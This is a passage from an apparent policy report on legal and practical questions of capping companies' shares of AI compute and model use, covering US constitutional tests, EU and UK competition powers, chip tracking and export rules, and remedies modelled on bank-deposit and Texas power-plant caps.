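Intermediate scrutiny applies only if a cap burdens speech. A cloud company that rents out chips doesn't choose what its customers compute, so it has a weaker claim to be speaking than a cable company. The same chips can forecast the weather or search for new drugs. A court would probably treat a cap on rentable capacity as economic regulation and uphold it if Congress had a rational basis.

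A developer that uses its own chips to run a chatbot has a better argument, since it can compare the chips to printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper newspapers used. The tax exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of ink and paper a year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. The Court objected that the state had singled out the press, and then a small group within the press. A compute cap that applied only to chatbot companies would be open to the same objection. A cap on every large owner of AI chips, regardless of what the chips are used for, would be safer.

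Even if a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the cap could survive. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American users. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and held that it satisfied intermediate scrutiny. Congress's reason was that a foreign adversary could collect data on 170 million Americans. A cap on American companies would need a different justification and evidence to support it.

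### Offering a model to the public

A limit on how many people may use one company's model would be much like the cable cap, because a company at the limit would have to turn people away. Whether that burdens speech depends on whether a model's output is speech or users have a right to receive it.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed her 14-year-old son's suicide on his use of the company's chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that criticises the decision. She did let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, emphasises that she was ruling on an early motion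 and found only that the company had not yet explained why such output is speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, contrasts her ruling with a Georgia state court's suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive.

The digital-rights group EFF argues that a model's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users, and that users have a right to receive information. Without First Amendment protection, EFF says, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* (Lyons, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for many chatbot outputs. Garcia's lawyers, arguing against protection, cited a 1980s case in which an appeals court would not hear a claim on behalf of a talking cat because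 a cat isn't a person (National Constitution Center, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

Arguing that an AI model has no speech rights doesn't help much in defending a cap. The company and its users still have speech rights, and a user whom the company turns away to comply with the cap loses access to the model's output regardless of who counts as its author. The better defence is that the user can go to a rival. That works if the rival's model is nearly as good, but less well if only the company over the limit has a model that can do the job.

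Companies can also claim protection for the choices behind a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to show and how to rank them. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests or to trust some sources over others. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the protection would cover choices a company leaves to an AI tool.

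Since the question is open, the drafters of an access cap should assume that the First Amendment applies and aim to pass the intermediate test. A cap on each developer's share of paid use, adopted to restrain prices, would have a purpose unrelated to the content of the models' output. A version of Germany's audience-share test would be much riskier. If the regulator gave some topics more weight than others, a court might well find that the law regulates speech by its content and apply the strictest test. The cable cap avoided this problem by counting subscribers regardless of what they watched.

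An access cap would also have to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The company would suggest milder rules, such as a duty to sell API access on equal terms or a ban on exclusive deals to install one assistant on every phone. Congress would need evidence that these rules would be inadequate before it could justify making a company turn users away.

### Compensation for forced sales

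The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If a company has to sell chips to get under a cap, the buyer pays for them, so any dispute would mainly be about how much the deadline lowered the price. Suppose a company owns 2.5 million H100-equivalents worth $20,000 each, or $50 billion in total, and has to sell 500,000 of them. If buyers pay only $14,000 each because they know the company has to sell, it loses $3 billion, or 6% of the value of all its chips.

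When a regulation reduces the value of property without transferring it to the government, courts usually decide whether it is a taking by weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A 6% loss would probably not be enough. Electricity regulation provides a useful precedent. A 1935 law made utility holding companies give up scattered subsidiaries, and in 1946 the Supreme Court rejected one company's claim that this was an unconstitutional taking. The company could sell the subsidiaries or distribute their shares to its own shareholders, so the owners would keep the value.

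Senator Sanders's proposed fund would be harder to defend, because companies would have to give it half their shares without compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation when it required them to hand over part of their crop.

### Could a state act alone?

Texas has capped power-plant ownership since 1999, so a state can adopt an ownership cap. But the Constitution prevents states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers and refiners from operating petrol stations, although all the companies it affected were from other states. A state law separating cloud services from AI models might survive on the same reasoning.

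Geography would be a bigger problem for a state cap on compute. If California capped each company's share of the chips in California, a company at the limit could build in Nevada and serve the same customers. If California capped each company's share of all American chips, it would be trying to control data centres in other states, and courts would be much more sceptical. A cap on each company's share of model use by Californians would avoid both problems, but it would have to pass the free-speech test.

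The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In it he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a state's cap violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute.

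Congress could override a state cap directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But under Trump's order, his advisers are to draft a national law that would replace conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, among others. Such a law might spare a state cap on chips but override one on model access.

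### Drafting a cap that courts can uphold

A cap would be easiest to defend in court if Congress set the percentage itself, because courts defer to Congress's predictions and can't strike down a statute for failing to meet the standards of administrative law. But Congress rarely revises such numbers. It left the television ownership cap unchanged for 22 years, and the AI industry changes much faster than television.

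As a compromise, Congress could set a range, such as 20% to 35%, and let an agency choose a number within it. The statute could add that the top of the range applies if a court rejects the agency's number. The cable cap had no such fallback, so the 2009 ruling left no limit in place.

The statute should also prohibit companies from exceeding the cap, instead of telling an agency to adopt a rule, and specify whether the agency may raise or lower the cap. That would avoid a dispute like the one over the FCC's power to repeal its television cap.

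Waivers need limits too. To avoid another waiver like Nexstar's, Congress could require a public vote by the agency's full membership and set a maximum, for instance five percentage points above the cap. But a maximum would also block the occasional larger deal that was harmless.

Reviews should be frequent, probably annual, but they can undermine a cap, as the compulsory reviews of the television limit did. A statute could avoid this by confining each review to the range Congress has set. It could also require reviews to use recent data, which the FCC's 2008 cable calculation lacked.

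The agency would have to publish its evidence together with the cap, because companies can sue immediately. Comcast could challenge the FCC's cap before the FCC enforced it. It established its right to sue with little more than a senior vice president's statement that it would have pursued an unnamed acquisition without the limit. For AI, the published record should include the formula, total compute, the factors for converting between chips, and evidence of how often developers fail to obtain compute and why. The agency could keep individual companies' figures confidential, but the judges would need to see them.

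### The Vivendi ruling

European courts ask a similar question about whether a cap suits its purpose. A 2005 Italian law barred any company with more than 40% of the revenue in Italy's electronic communications sector from earning more than 10% of the revenue in a much broader media category that included television, newspapers and advertising. Agence Europe's *Italian legislation restricting access of undertakings from other Member States* sets out both thresholds. The French company Vivendi already had a large stake in Telecom Italia when it bought about 28.8% of Mediaset in 2016. The Italian regulator ordered it to reduce one of the two holdings.

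In September 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that the Italian limit violated EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The provision of Italian law preventing Vivendi from acquiring 28%* (2020) explains that the limit restricted freedom of establishment, the right of companies from one member state to do business in another. CDE Almería's *The CJEU rules against the Italian law which prevents Vivendi from acquiring* notes that the Court accepted media pluralism as a possible justification. But the limit had to be suited to protecting pluralism and no stricter than necessary. To decide whether it was suitable, the Court examined the connection between the thresholds and the threat to pluralism, according to MediaLaws' *The CJEU rules that certain anti-concentration limits set forth by Italian legislation*.

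It found hardly any connection. The regulator had defined electronic communications so narrowly that it left out consumer mobile phone services, by then an important way of getting news. The 10% threshold was also a poor measure of influence because it combined very different markets. If all these media together earned €20 billion and newspapers earned €1 billion of that, a company that owned every newspaper would have only 5% of the total and comply, while a company with 11% of each market would be over the limit without dominating any of them. The regulator also counted the revenue of companies in which Vivendi had only a minority stake, so the same revenue could count towards two companies.

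A member state that capped AI compute to protect diversity of opinion would probably fail this test, since a company's share of chips is a poor measure of how many people get their news from its models. A cap on rentable capacity, adopted to keep several suppliers available to developers, would have a much clearer connection to its aim. The ruling also matters for attribution rules, because a government that counted one leased cluster towards an owner, a user and an investor would need evidence that each could influence what the cluster does.

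### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission order structural changes, which could include selling a business, but only after repeated breaches. The Commission must first have issued at least three decisions within eight years finding that a gatekeeper broke the Act's main duties. It must then show, in an investigation that may last a year or more, that the company has maintained or strengthened its position. Any remedy must be proportionate and necessary to make the company comply.

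In the same circumstances, the Commission can temporarily ban the gatekeeper from acquiring other digital companies, but only in services that the breaches affected. The ban would not stop a cloud company from ordering more chips or building data centres, so its share of compute could keep rising during the ban.

Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about every merger they plan in the digital sector, however small. That would help a regulator track who controls what, but the duty covers only deals that transfer control, so it probably would not have applied to Google's 14% stake in Anthropic.

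These powers do not yet apply to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. The European Commission opened its two investigations of them on 18 November 2025, with a target of finishing within twelve months. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November 2026 that the Commission was set to designate both services within weeks. The companies would face the Act's existing duties and new conditions, which CNA's sources declined to describe. Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business, but a percentage cap would apply the same measure to all three companies.

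Structural remedies for the cloud are probably years away. If the Commission designated the services in December, the companies would have until June 2027 to comply. If it then opened three proceedings together and completed them in a year, they would end in mid-2028, and a further year's investigation would end in mid-2029. The process could be faster, because breaches involving other services, such as Amazon's marketplace, also count. But according to The Business Times, the Act's fines so far have gone to Apple, Meta and Google, not to Amazon or Microsoft.

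The Commission is also examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, in an 18-month investigation that runs until May 2027. In *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects that any changes could be made through a delegated act, which updates the existing duties without a new law. A delegated act could more easily add a duty to supply AI developers on fair terms than a limit on market share, which would be a different kind of rule.

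For AI models, the Commission's options are narrower. The Act covers a fixed list of services that includes virtual assistants but not AI models themselves. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), its April review of the Act, contains no proposed amendments, but in it the Commission promised to consider whether some AI services are virtual assistants. By then the Commission had designated 23 services, none of them an assistant. The Act also lets the Commission impose a few duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will soon. This could include a fast-growing AI developer if its product counted as an assistant.

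### The United Kingdom

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there. Under a 2024 law, the authority can then set rules for the company's conduct and, if it finds harm to competition, order changes, including the sale of parts of the business. Unlike the European Commission, it doesn't have to wait for three breaches, so it could force a sale sooner. But it has to justify each remedy by its effect on competition, and it can't set a general share limit.

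In July 2025 an inquiry group at the authority recommended that it consider this status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. That October, the authority gave Google the status in search. The designation covered AI-written summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant, an exclusion the authority said it would keep under review.

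## Checking compliance and bringing a company back under the limit

AI chips are easier to count than most things a government might want to cap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power, and that very few companies make the chips. Because a chip can be in only one place at a time, it is also easier to track than a trained model, which a developer can copy in minutes.

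### Records a regulator could compare

Chip designers know how many chips they ship and to whom, so a regulator could start with their sales records. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a registry with a chain of custody, a record of each transfer. The proposal is meant to let governments pause the training of dangerous models, but a regulator could use the same register to check compliance with a cap. It would list each chip's type, serial number, owner, site and main user, with the dates the owner installed and retired it. Google would have to register the TPUs it designs for itself, since many never go through an ordinary sale.

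The regulator could then compare the register with other records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers report shipping 1 million H100-equivalents to a company, which lists 900,000 as installed and 60,000 as waiting for installation. The regulator would ask about the missing 40,000. It could also check the company's electricity. Epoch AI estimates about 980 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the installed chips should need about 920 megawatts. If the company's sites have 1,000 megawatts, they could hold another 80,000 H100-equivalents, or the company may have less efficient chips, such as Amazon's Trainium2. Because of this uncertainty, the regulator can use power records to find an undeclared data centre, but not to catch small errors in a declared site's chip count.

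Inspections are better at finding small errors. An inspector could choose server racks at random and check whether their chips are in the register. If 5% of the racks hold unregistered chips, a sample of 60 racks has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a cap that counts use, auditors would also need cloud contracts and operating logs, which record whose jobs ran on which chips.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

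No federal rule appears to require companies to report how many AI chips they own in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large clusters, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Electricity reporting is further along. On 27 November the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and plans to begin in 2027. The proposal isn't final, and it's unclear whether companies would have to respond. The agency would publish only aggregate figures because a 2018 law restricts the answers to statistical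 uses. A regulator could use the survey to estimate the size of the industry, but couldn't use it as evidence against a particular company.

Companies may also resist. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that the agency used emergency powers in 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners but halted the survey after two of them sued.

Grid operators need to know about individual sites. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US federal decision requiring utilities to report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. It also says Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would add computing sites to one of the Energy Information Administration's regular forms. Aton's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (2026) reports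 that PJM had proposed a registry in July, under a plan that could also cut large users' power during shortages in 13 states.

A 50-megawatt threshold would be low enough to enforce a cap. A site of that size holds roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a company would need at least four smaller sites to hide 1% of that total. But a data centre that generates its own electricity might not appear in a register of grid customers.

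The European Union requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use every year. Malaysia's plans are closer to what a compute cap would need. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Chip location and smuggling

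Location checks are not yet compulsory in the United States, but Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year. Chip makers would also have to report credible evidence that their products had gone to restricted buyers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

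In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared methods of checking where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* favours a system based on pings, in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. CSET concludes that such a system is affordable and would produce useful leads, but has significant shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. CSET would add physical inspections and have a certified third party run the servers.

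A location ping can confirm that a chip is in Ohio, but not who owns or uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats checks on location, user and use as separate problems. Export controls depend heavily on location, but a share cap depends mostly on who owns the chips and how they are used. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not help count chips in the United States.

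The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits as the security mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects that companies could remove evidence before a scheduled visit and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The same concern applies to an ownership cap, since a company could put its chips in a friendly firm's name for the week of an audit.

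In the following smuggling cases, the chipmaker usually had a record of the first sale, but the authorities later lost track of the chips or their real owner. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries, and examined the ownership of one importer that had handled $4.6 billion of chips.

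Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was a large Nvidia customer when Commerce Department agents began investigating it for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025 and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A new office for compute caps would need enough staff to follow up the discrepancies it found.

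CNAS (2025), a security think tank, proposed that the bureau require notice of each export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips. This would provide some of the missing information about where chips go after their first sale. A cap would need the same rule for domestic transfers.

A company could evade a cap more easily by putting chips in another company's name than by hiding them, so smuggling is a somewhat misleading guide to evasion. Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's compute. To conceal that much, an American hyperscaler would have to deceive its auditors, lenders and electricity suppliers as well as the regulator. To find chips held in another company's name, inspectors would need to spend much of their time on contracts and corporate ownership.

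### Compute held abroad

A government can require any company that does business in its territory to report its worldwide holdings. Tax authorities already require large multinationals to report revenue, profits and tangible assets country by country. A company could still give false figures for a data centre in a country that refuses to admit inspectors, but the regulator could check those figures against the chip makers' sales.

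The United States has more influence than other countries because most AI chips use American technology. Its export rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That threshold is the capacity of about 750 H100s.

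The rule closes a gap between owning chips and using them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent them in neighbouring countries, where demand then rose.

Several of the rule's methods would also work for a cap. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that data centres linked to operate as a single pool count together towards the threshold, so a company can't avoid it by dividing its chips among several buildings. If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customer checks, the exporter must assume the data centre has a prohibited customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to keep a running total of the compute they provide to each group of related customers, which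 a regulator would need to enforce a cap on use.

The rule can also apply to chips already in place. A data centre abroad that later begins to provide restricted access needs a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States could make exports conditional on reports of any later change in owner or main user. Exporters already have to file monthly reports on shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

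Other countries have less leverage than the United States. Brazil could count the chips on its territory and demand worldwide figures from companies that sell there, but it couldn't stop Nvidia from supplying a company that refused. But American leverage works best on companies that need American technology, and it would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

### Why model use is harder to audit

A regulator that doubts a company's chip count can inspect the data center. It has no comparable way to check model use, because the developer holds most of the records. Even the developer has no record of use when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. Cloud companies hold the billing records of customers who use a model through them, and many applications don't disclose which model they use.

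Developers' models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different counts. A regulator could instead compare the tokens a developer reports with the chips it uses to serve customers. But a small model can produce many times as many tokens per chip as a large one, and better software can raise output without new hardware. A large discrepancy would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove that the figures were false.

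A practical reason to base an access cap on spending is that payments are easier to verify than free use. The regulator could require developers and cloud companies to report the same sales separately, then match the two sets of figures and compare them with audited accounts. Free use produces no sales records to compare. Auditing a cap on influence over opinion would be harder still, because someone would have to read a sample of private conversations to learn what people ask about.

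### The bank-deposit limit

A law that caps a company's share has to specify whether every way of exceeding the cap is a breach. US banking law limits only acquisitions. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 made it easier for banks to expand across state lines, and Congress included a limit to reassure people who feared that a few giant banks would take over. The statute forbids regulators to approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10% of all insured deposits in the country (reproduced in *Market Share Cap* by ILSR, a campaign group for local business).

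A separate 30% limit applies within a state where both banks already have branches. States can change or abolish it, and ILSR reports that more than 15 abolished theirs over ten years, often at the request of bank lobbyists. In 2010 Congress added a national limit on a financial company's share of the industry's liabilities, which also applies only to acquisitions.

A bank is allowed to pass 10% by attracting depositors. Tully (2023), in *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had each passed 10% by 2014, having grown partly by rescuing Washington Mutual, Merrill Lynch and Wachovia during the financial crisis. For the next decade the limit essentially prevented all three from buying another bank, as Congress had written it to do. But JPMorgan and Bank of America roughly doubled their deposits between 2014 and 2022 without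 breaching it.

The statute also lets regulators approve a purchase, whatever the buyer's share, if the bank being bought is in default, in danger of default or receiving help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

First Republic, a Californian bank, failed in 2023 after many of its wealthy customers withdrew their money. On 1 May JPMorgan won an auction for nearly all its assets and took on $92 billion of its deposits. The FDIC lent JPMorgan $50 billion and agreed to cover up to 80% of losses on certain property loans. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) points out that JPMorgan needed an exception to buy the bank because it was already over the limit.

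JPMorgan's share of deposits depends on the measure. *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits* puts it at 11.2% before the First Republic purchase, with $1.95 trillion at its American offices out of $17.45 trillion nationally. Tully's figure of 16.1% for the end of 2022 evidently comes from a different count. By the first measure, First Republic's deposits would have raised JPMorgan's share to about 11.7%.

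The exception for failing banks is easy to defend in a crisis, when a regulator has a weekend to find a buyer and the largest bank can afford the best offer. But it lets the largest banks grow when their rivals are weakest. A similar exception in AI could let a hyperscaler buy a bankrupt cloud company with hundreds of thousands of chips. A cap could allow the purchase but require the buyer to sell the excess within a year.

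### Should the cap cover growth?

A limit like the one for banks would exempt internal growth, including orders for new chips, so it would hardly have affected the main owners of AI compute. Google more than tripled its holdings in 2025, mostly through new chips. The FCC's cable cap had a similar exception for customers a company gained by building its own network.

There is a good argument for exempting growth that comes from building. A company that builds a data centre adds to the total supply of compute, whereas one that buys a rival's data centre only changes who owns existing compute. Companies would also have less reason to build if they might later have to sell.

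However, chip factories can't expand quickly, so when they are running at full capacity, an advanced chip that one company orders is one that another can't have, much as if the first had bought it from the second. Merger law also already covers many of the acquisitions that a limit modelled on the banking rule would catch. A legislature concerned about how much compute one company has should therefore apply the limit to growth as well as acquisitions, though it could give companies time to adjust.

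### How fast a company over the cap can grow

A company over the cap may not have to shrink if total compute is growing. Suppose total compute grows by a factor of g in a year, and a company begins the year with share s. If the total starts at T, the company starts with sT, and a cap of c lets it have cgT at the end of the year. It can therefore multiply its own compute by at most cgT/(sT), or gc/s.

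If a company has 25% of total compute, the cap is 20% and the total grows 2.5-fold, the company can double its compute (2.5 × 20/25 = 2) and be at the cap. If the total doesn't grow, the company has to sell a fifth of its chips (1 × 20/25 = 0.8).

| Growth in total compute over the year | Starting share of 22% | Starting share of 25% | Starting share of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 0.91 | × 0.8 | × 0.5 |
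| 1.5-fold | × 1.36 | × 1.2 | × 0.75 |
| 2.5-fold | × 2.27 | × 2 | × 1.25 |
| 3-fold | × 2.73 | × 2.4 | × 1.5 |

Growth of 2.5-fold is realistic. If companies buy 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as the 13 million H100-equivalents they bought in 2025, the world's stock will grow from 20 million to about 52 million, or 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's newer measure, the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A company that started that year with 25% of this capacity could have expanded its own capacity almost 3.7-fold and still met a 20% cap by the end.

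If world compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, Google could grow from 5 million H100-equivalents to 10 million under a 20% cap. That increase of 5 million would be larger than the 3.6 million it added in 2025, but its share of the year's new compute would have to fall from 27% to about 17%.

A company has to order chips before it knows how much total compute will grow. Suppose a company with 25% of the total doubles its compute, expecting the total to grow 2.5-fold and its own share to fall to 20%. If the total only doubles, its share stays at 25%. The regulator could reduce this risk by setting a purchase allowance every quarter based on the latest official total. A company that kept to its allowance would not be in breach if its rivals then built less than expected, but its next allowance would be smaller.

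### Freezing purchases and selling data centres

The mildest remedy is to bar a company over the cap from adding compute until its share falls to the limit. A company with 25% meets a 20% cap once its rivals' combined compute has grown by a third, from three times its own to four times. If their compute grows 2.5-fold a year, this takes less than four months. A company with 40% would have to wait about 13 months. If rivals' compute did not grow, the freeze would not reduce the company's share. The freeze would need to cover leases and self-designed chips as well as purchases. It would also delay projects already under way, and some of the chips the company had ordered might not suit anyone else.

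A sale works even if the market isn't growing, but data centres are hard to divide. A single campus may hold hundreds of thousands of chips that share a power connection and a network. A buyer would need the site, the electricity contracts and many of the staff, and it might not have software that works well with the seller's own chips. The company might also sell its oldest chips. The regulator should therefore approve both the assets being sold and the buyer, which would have to stay under the cap after the purchase.

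The deadline largely determines whether a sale happens. The 2004 television law gave companies two years to get back under the limit. If total compute grew 2.5-fold in each of two years, a company with 25% could multiply its own compute by five in that time and still comply with a 20% cap without selling anything. A six-month deadline would be more effective, though it would lower the price a forced seller could get.

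Fines would have to be large to deter companies from exceeding a cap. If Google had 1 million H100-equivalents more than a cap allowed and rented them out at $2 an hour each, it could take in about $17.5 billion a year, so a $100 million fine would be a minor expense.

### Auctions of power-plant capacity

A company can also keep its assets and auction the right to use some of them. When Texas opened its retail electricity market to competition in January 2002, state law required utilities to auction rights to at least 15% of their generating capacity. The requirement lasted up to five years, ending sooner if competing retailers came to supply 40% of the power used by households and small businesses in the utility's area. The utilities sold the rights in blocks of 25 megawatts, for terms ranging from a month to two years. Buyers paid the auction price plus a charge for fuel and decided, within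 limits, when to take the power. The utility kept running the plants, and its retail affiliate could not bid.

The regulator also subtracted auctioned capacity from a company's total when applying the 20% ownership cap. A company that owned 22% of the region's capacity and auctioned 15% of its share would count as having 18.7%. Companies still over the cap had to submit a plan, which could include auctioning more capacity, selling plants or exchanging plants with a company in another region.

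Rival retailers got access to power without building plants, but some blocks went unsold. The cap and the auctions also did not end market power. The state's market monitor concluded that TXU, the largest generator, had pushed up wholesale prices in the summer of 2005, and the company later paid $15 million to settle the case.

France held similar auctions for longer. In 2001 its state-owned power company, EDF, wanted to buy a large stake in the German utility EnBW. The European Commission feared the deal would remove EnBW as a likely competitor in France, but approved it after EDF promised rivals access to 6,000 megawatts of French generating capacity, about 6% of EDF's total. EDF sold most of this capacity as virtual power plants, contracts that gave buyers electricity as if they owned part of a plant. Buyers bid a monthly fee for the capacity and paid a set price for each megawatt-hour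 they took. Contracts initially ran from three months to three years.

EDF held the auctions about every three months from September 2001 until November 2011, when the Commission released it from the obligation after it sold its EnBW stake. The auctions gave competitors and traders a regular source of power, but EDF still generated more than four fifths of France's electricity when they ended. By then, a new French law had given competing suppliers the right to buy up to 100 terawatt-hours a year of EDF's nuclear power at a regulated price, which suggests that the government did not think the auctions had created enough competition.

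### From power plants to AI clusters

The basic contract would work well for AI. An unused hour of chip time is lost, as is an idle hour at a power plant, so owners of either can sell capacity by the month or year and charge separately for running costs. An owner with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and a 25% share could meet a 20% cap by auctioning rights to 500,000 of them. At about 980 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a block the size of those in Texas would be roughly 25,000, somewhat more than the 20,000 H100s xAI used to train Grok 2. The owner would keep its buildings, and if demand collapsed, it could take the chips back when the contracts ended.

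Computing capacity is less uniform than electricity, where a megawatt-hour is the same whichever plant produces it. A developer that wins 25,000 chips in one cluster at auction can train a large model on them, whereas 1,000 chips at each of 25 sites may be suitable only for serving customers. The auction rules would have to specify the chip type, network and location, and prevent the owner from offering only its worst clusters.

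Buyers of compute would also have to trust the owner more than buyers of electricity do. EDF could see how much power a rival took but learned little about the rival's business. The owner of a cluster can see when a tenant is training a large model, and without strong safeguards it might be able to copy the model. An independent operator could run the auctioned clusters instead, at extra cost.

The length of the rights matters more for chips than for power plants. A plant runs for decades, but chips can become outdated within a few years, so a four-year right could cover most of a chip's useful life. A right of a few months would hardly reduce the owner's control, because the tenant would soon need to renew. Rights of two or three years, with an option to move to newer chips, would be a reasonable compromise. As with leases, the capacity should count towards the owner's share again near the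 end of the contract.

Finally, the highest bidders might be companies that already have a lot of compute. At $2 an hour, a block of 25,000 H100-equivalents costs about $440 million a year, which OpenAI could pay far more easily than a new developer. Texas excluded only the seller's retail affiliate from bidding. An AI auction would need to count each buyer's new capacity towards its share, and might reserve some blocks for developers with little compute.

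In a fast-growing market, a regulator should use a quarterly purchase allowance first, because it can bring a company under the cap without moving any chips. If the company is still over after six months, auctioning the excess would be less disruptive than a forced sale. A forced sale makes most sense when growth has stopped or a company has repeatedly broken the auction rules.

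## Estimating what a cap would do to competition, safety and research

A 20% cap on AI compute, the percentage Texas uses for power plants, would constrain Google today if it applied to chip owners, but would constrain no one if it applied to chip users.

### A 20% cap on today's companies

Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 21%, is over the limit. To comply immediately, Google would have to sell about 1 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that almost 4 million are TPUs and most of the rest are Nvidia chips, so Google could comply by selling roughly all its Nvidia hardware. Those chips would be easier to sell than TPUs because more software runs on them, but Google's cloud business would lose customers who need them. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, might not lose any chips, because it used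 only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Google could sell chips it rents out instead.

Microsoft, with about 17%, could buy only about half of what Google would have to sell before reaching the cap. It also couldn't buy CoreWeave, which has about 4%, although Amazon could.

A cap on cloud spending would bind a different company, Amazon. ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026) puts Amazon at 26% of the market, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. Only about a third of cloud spending is on AI services.

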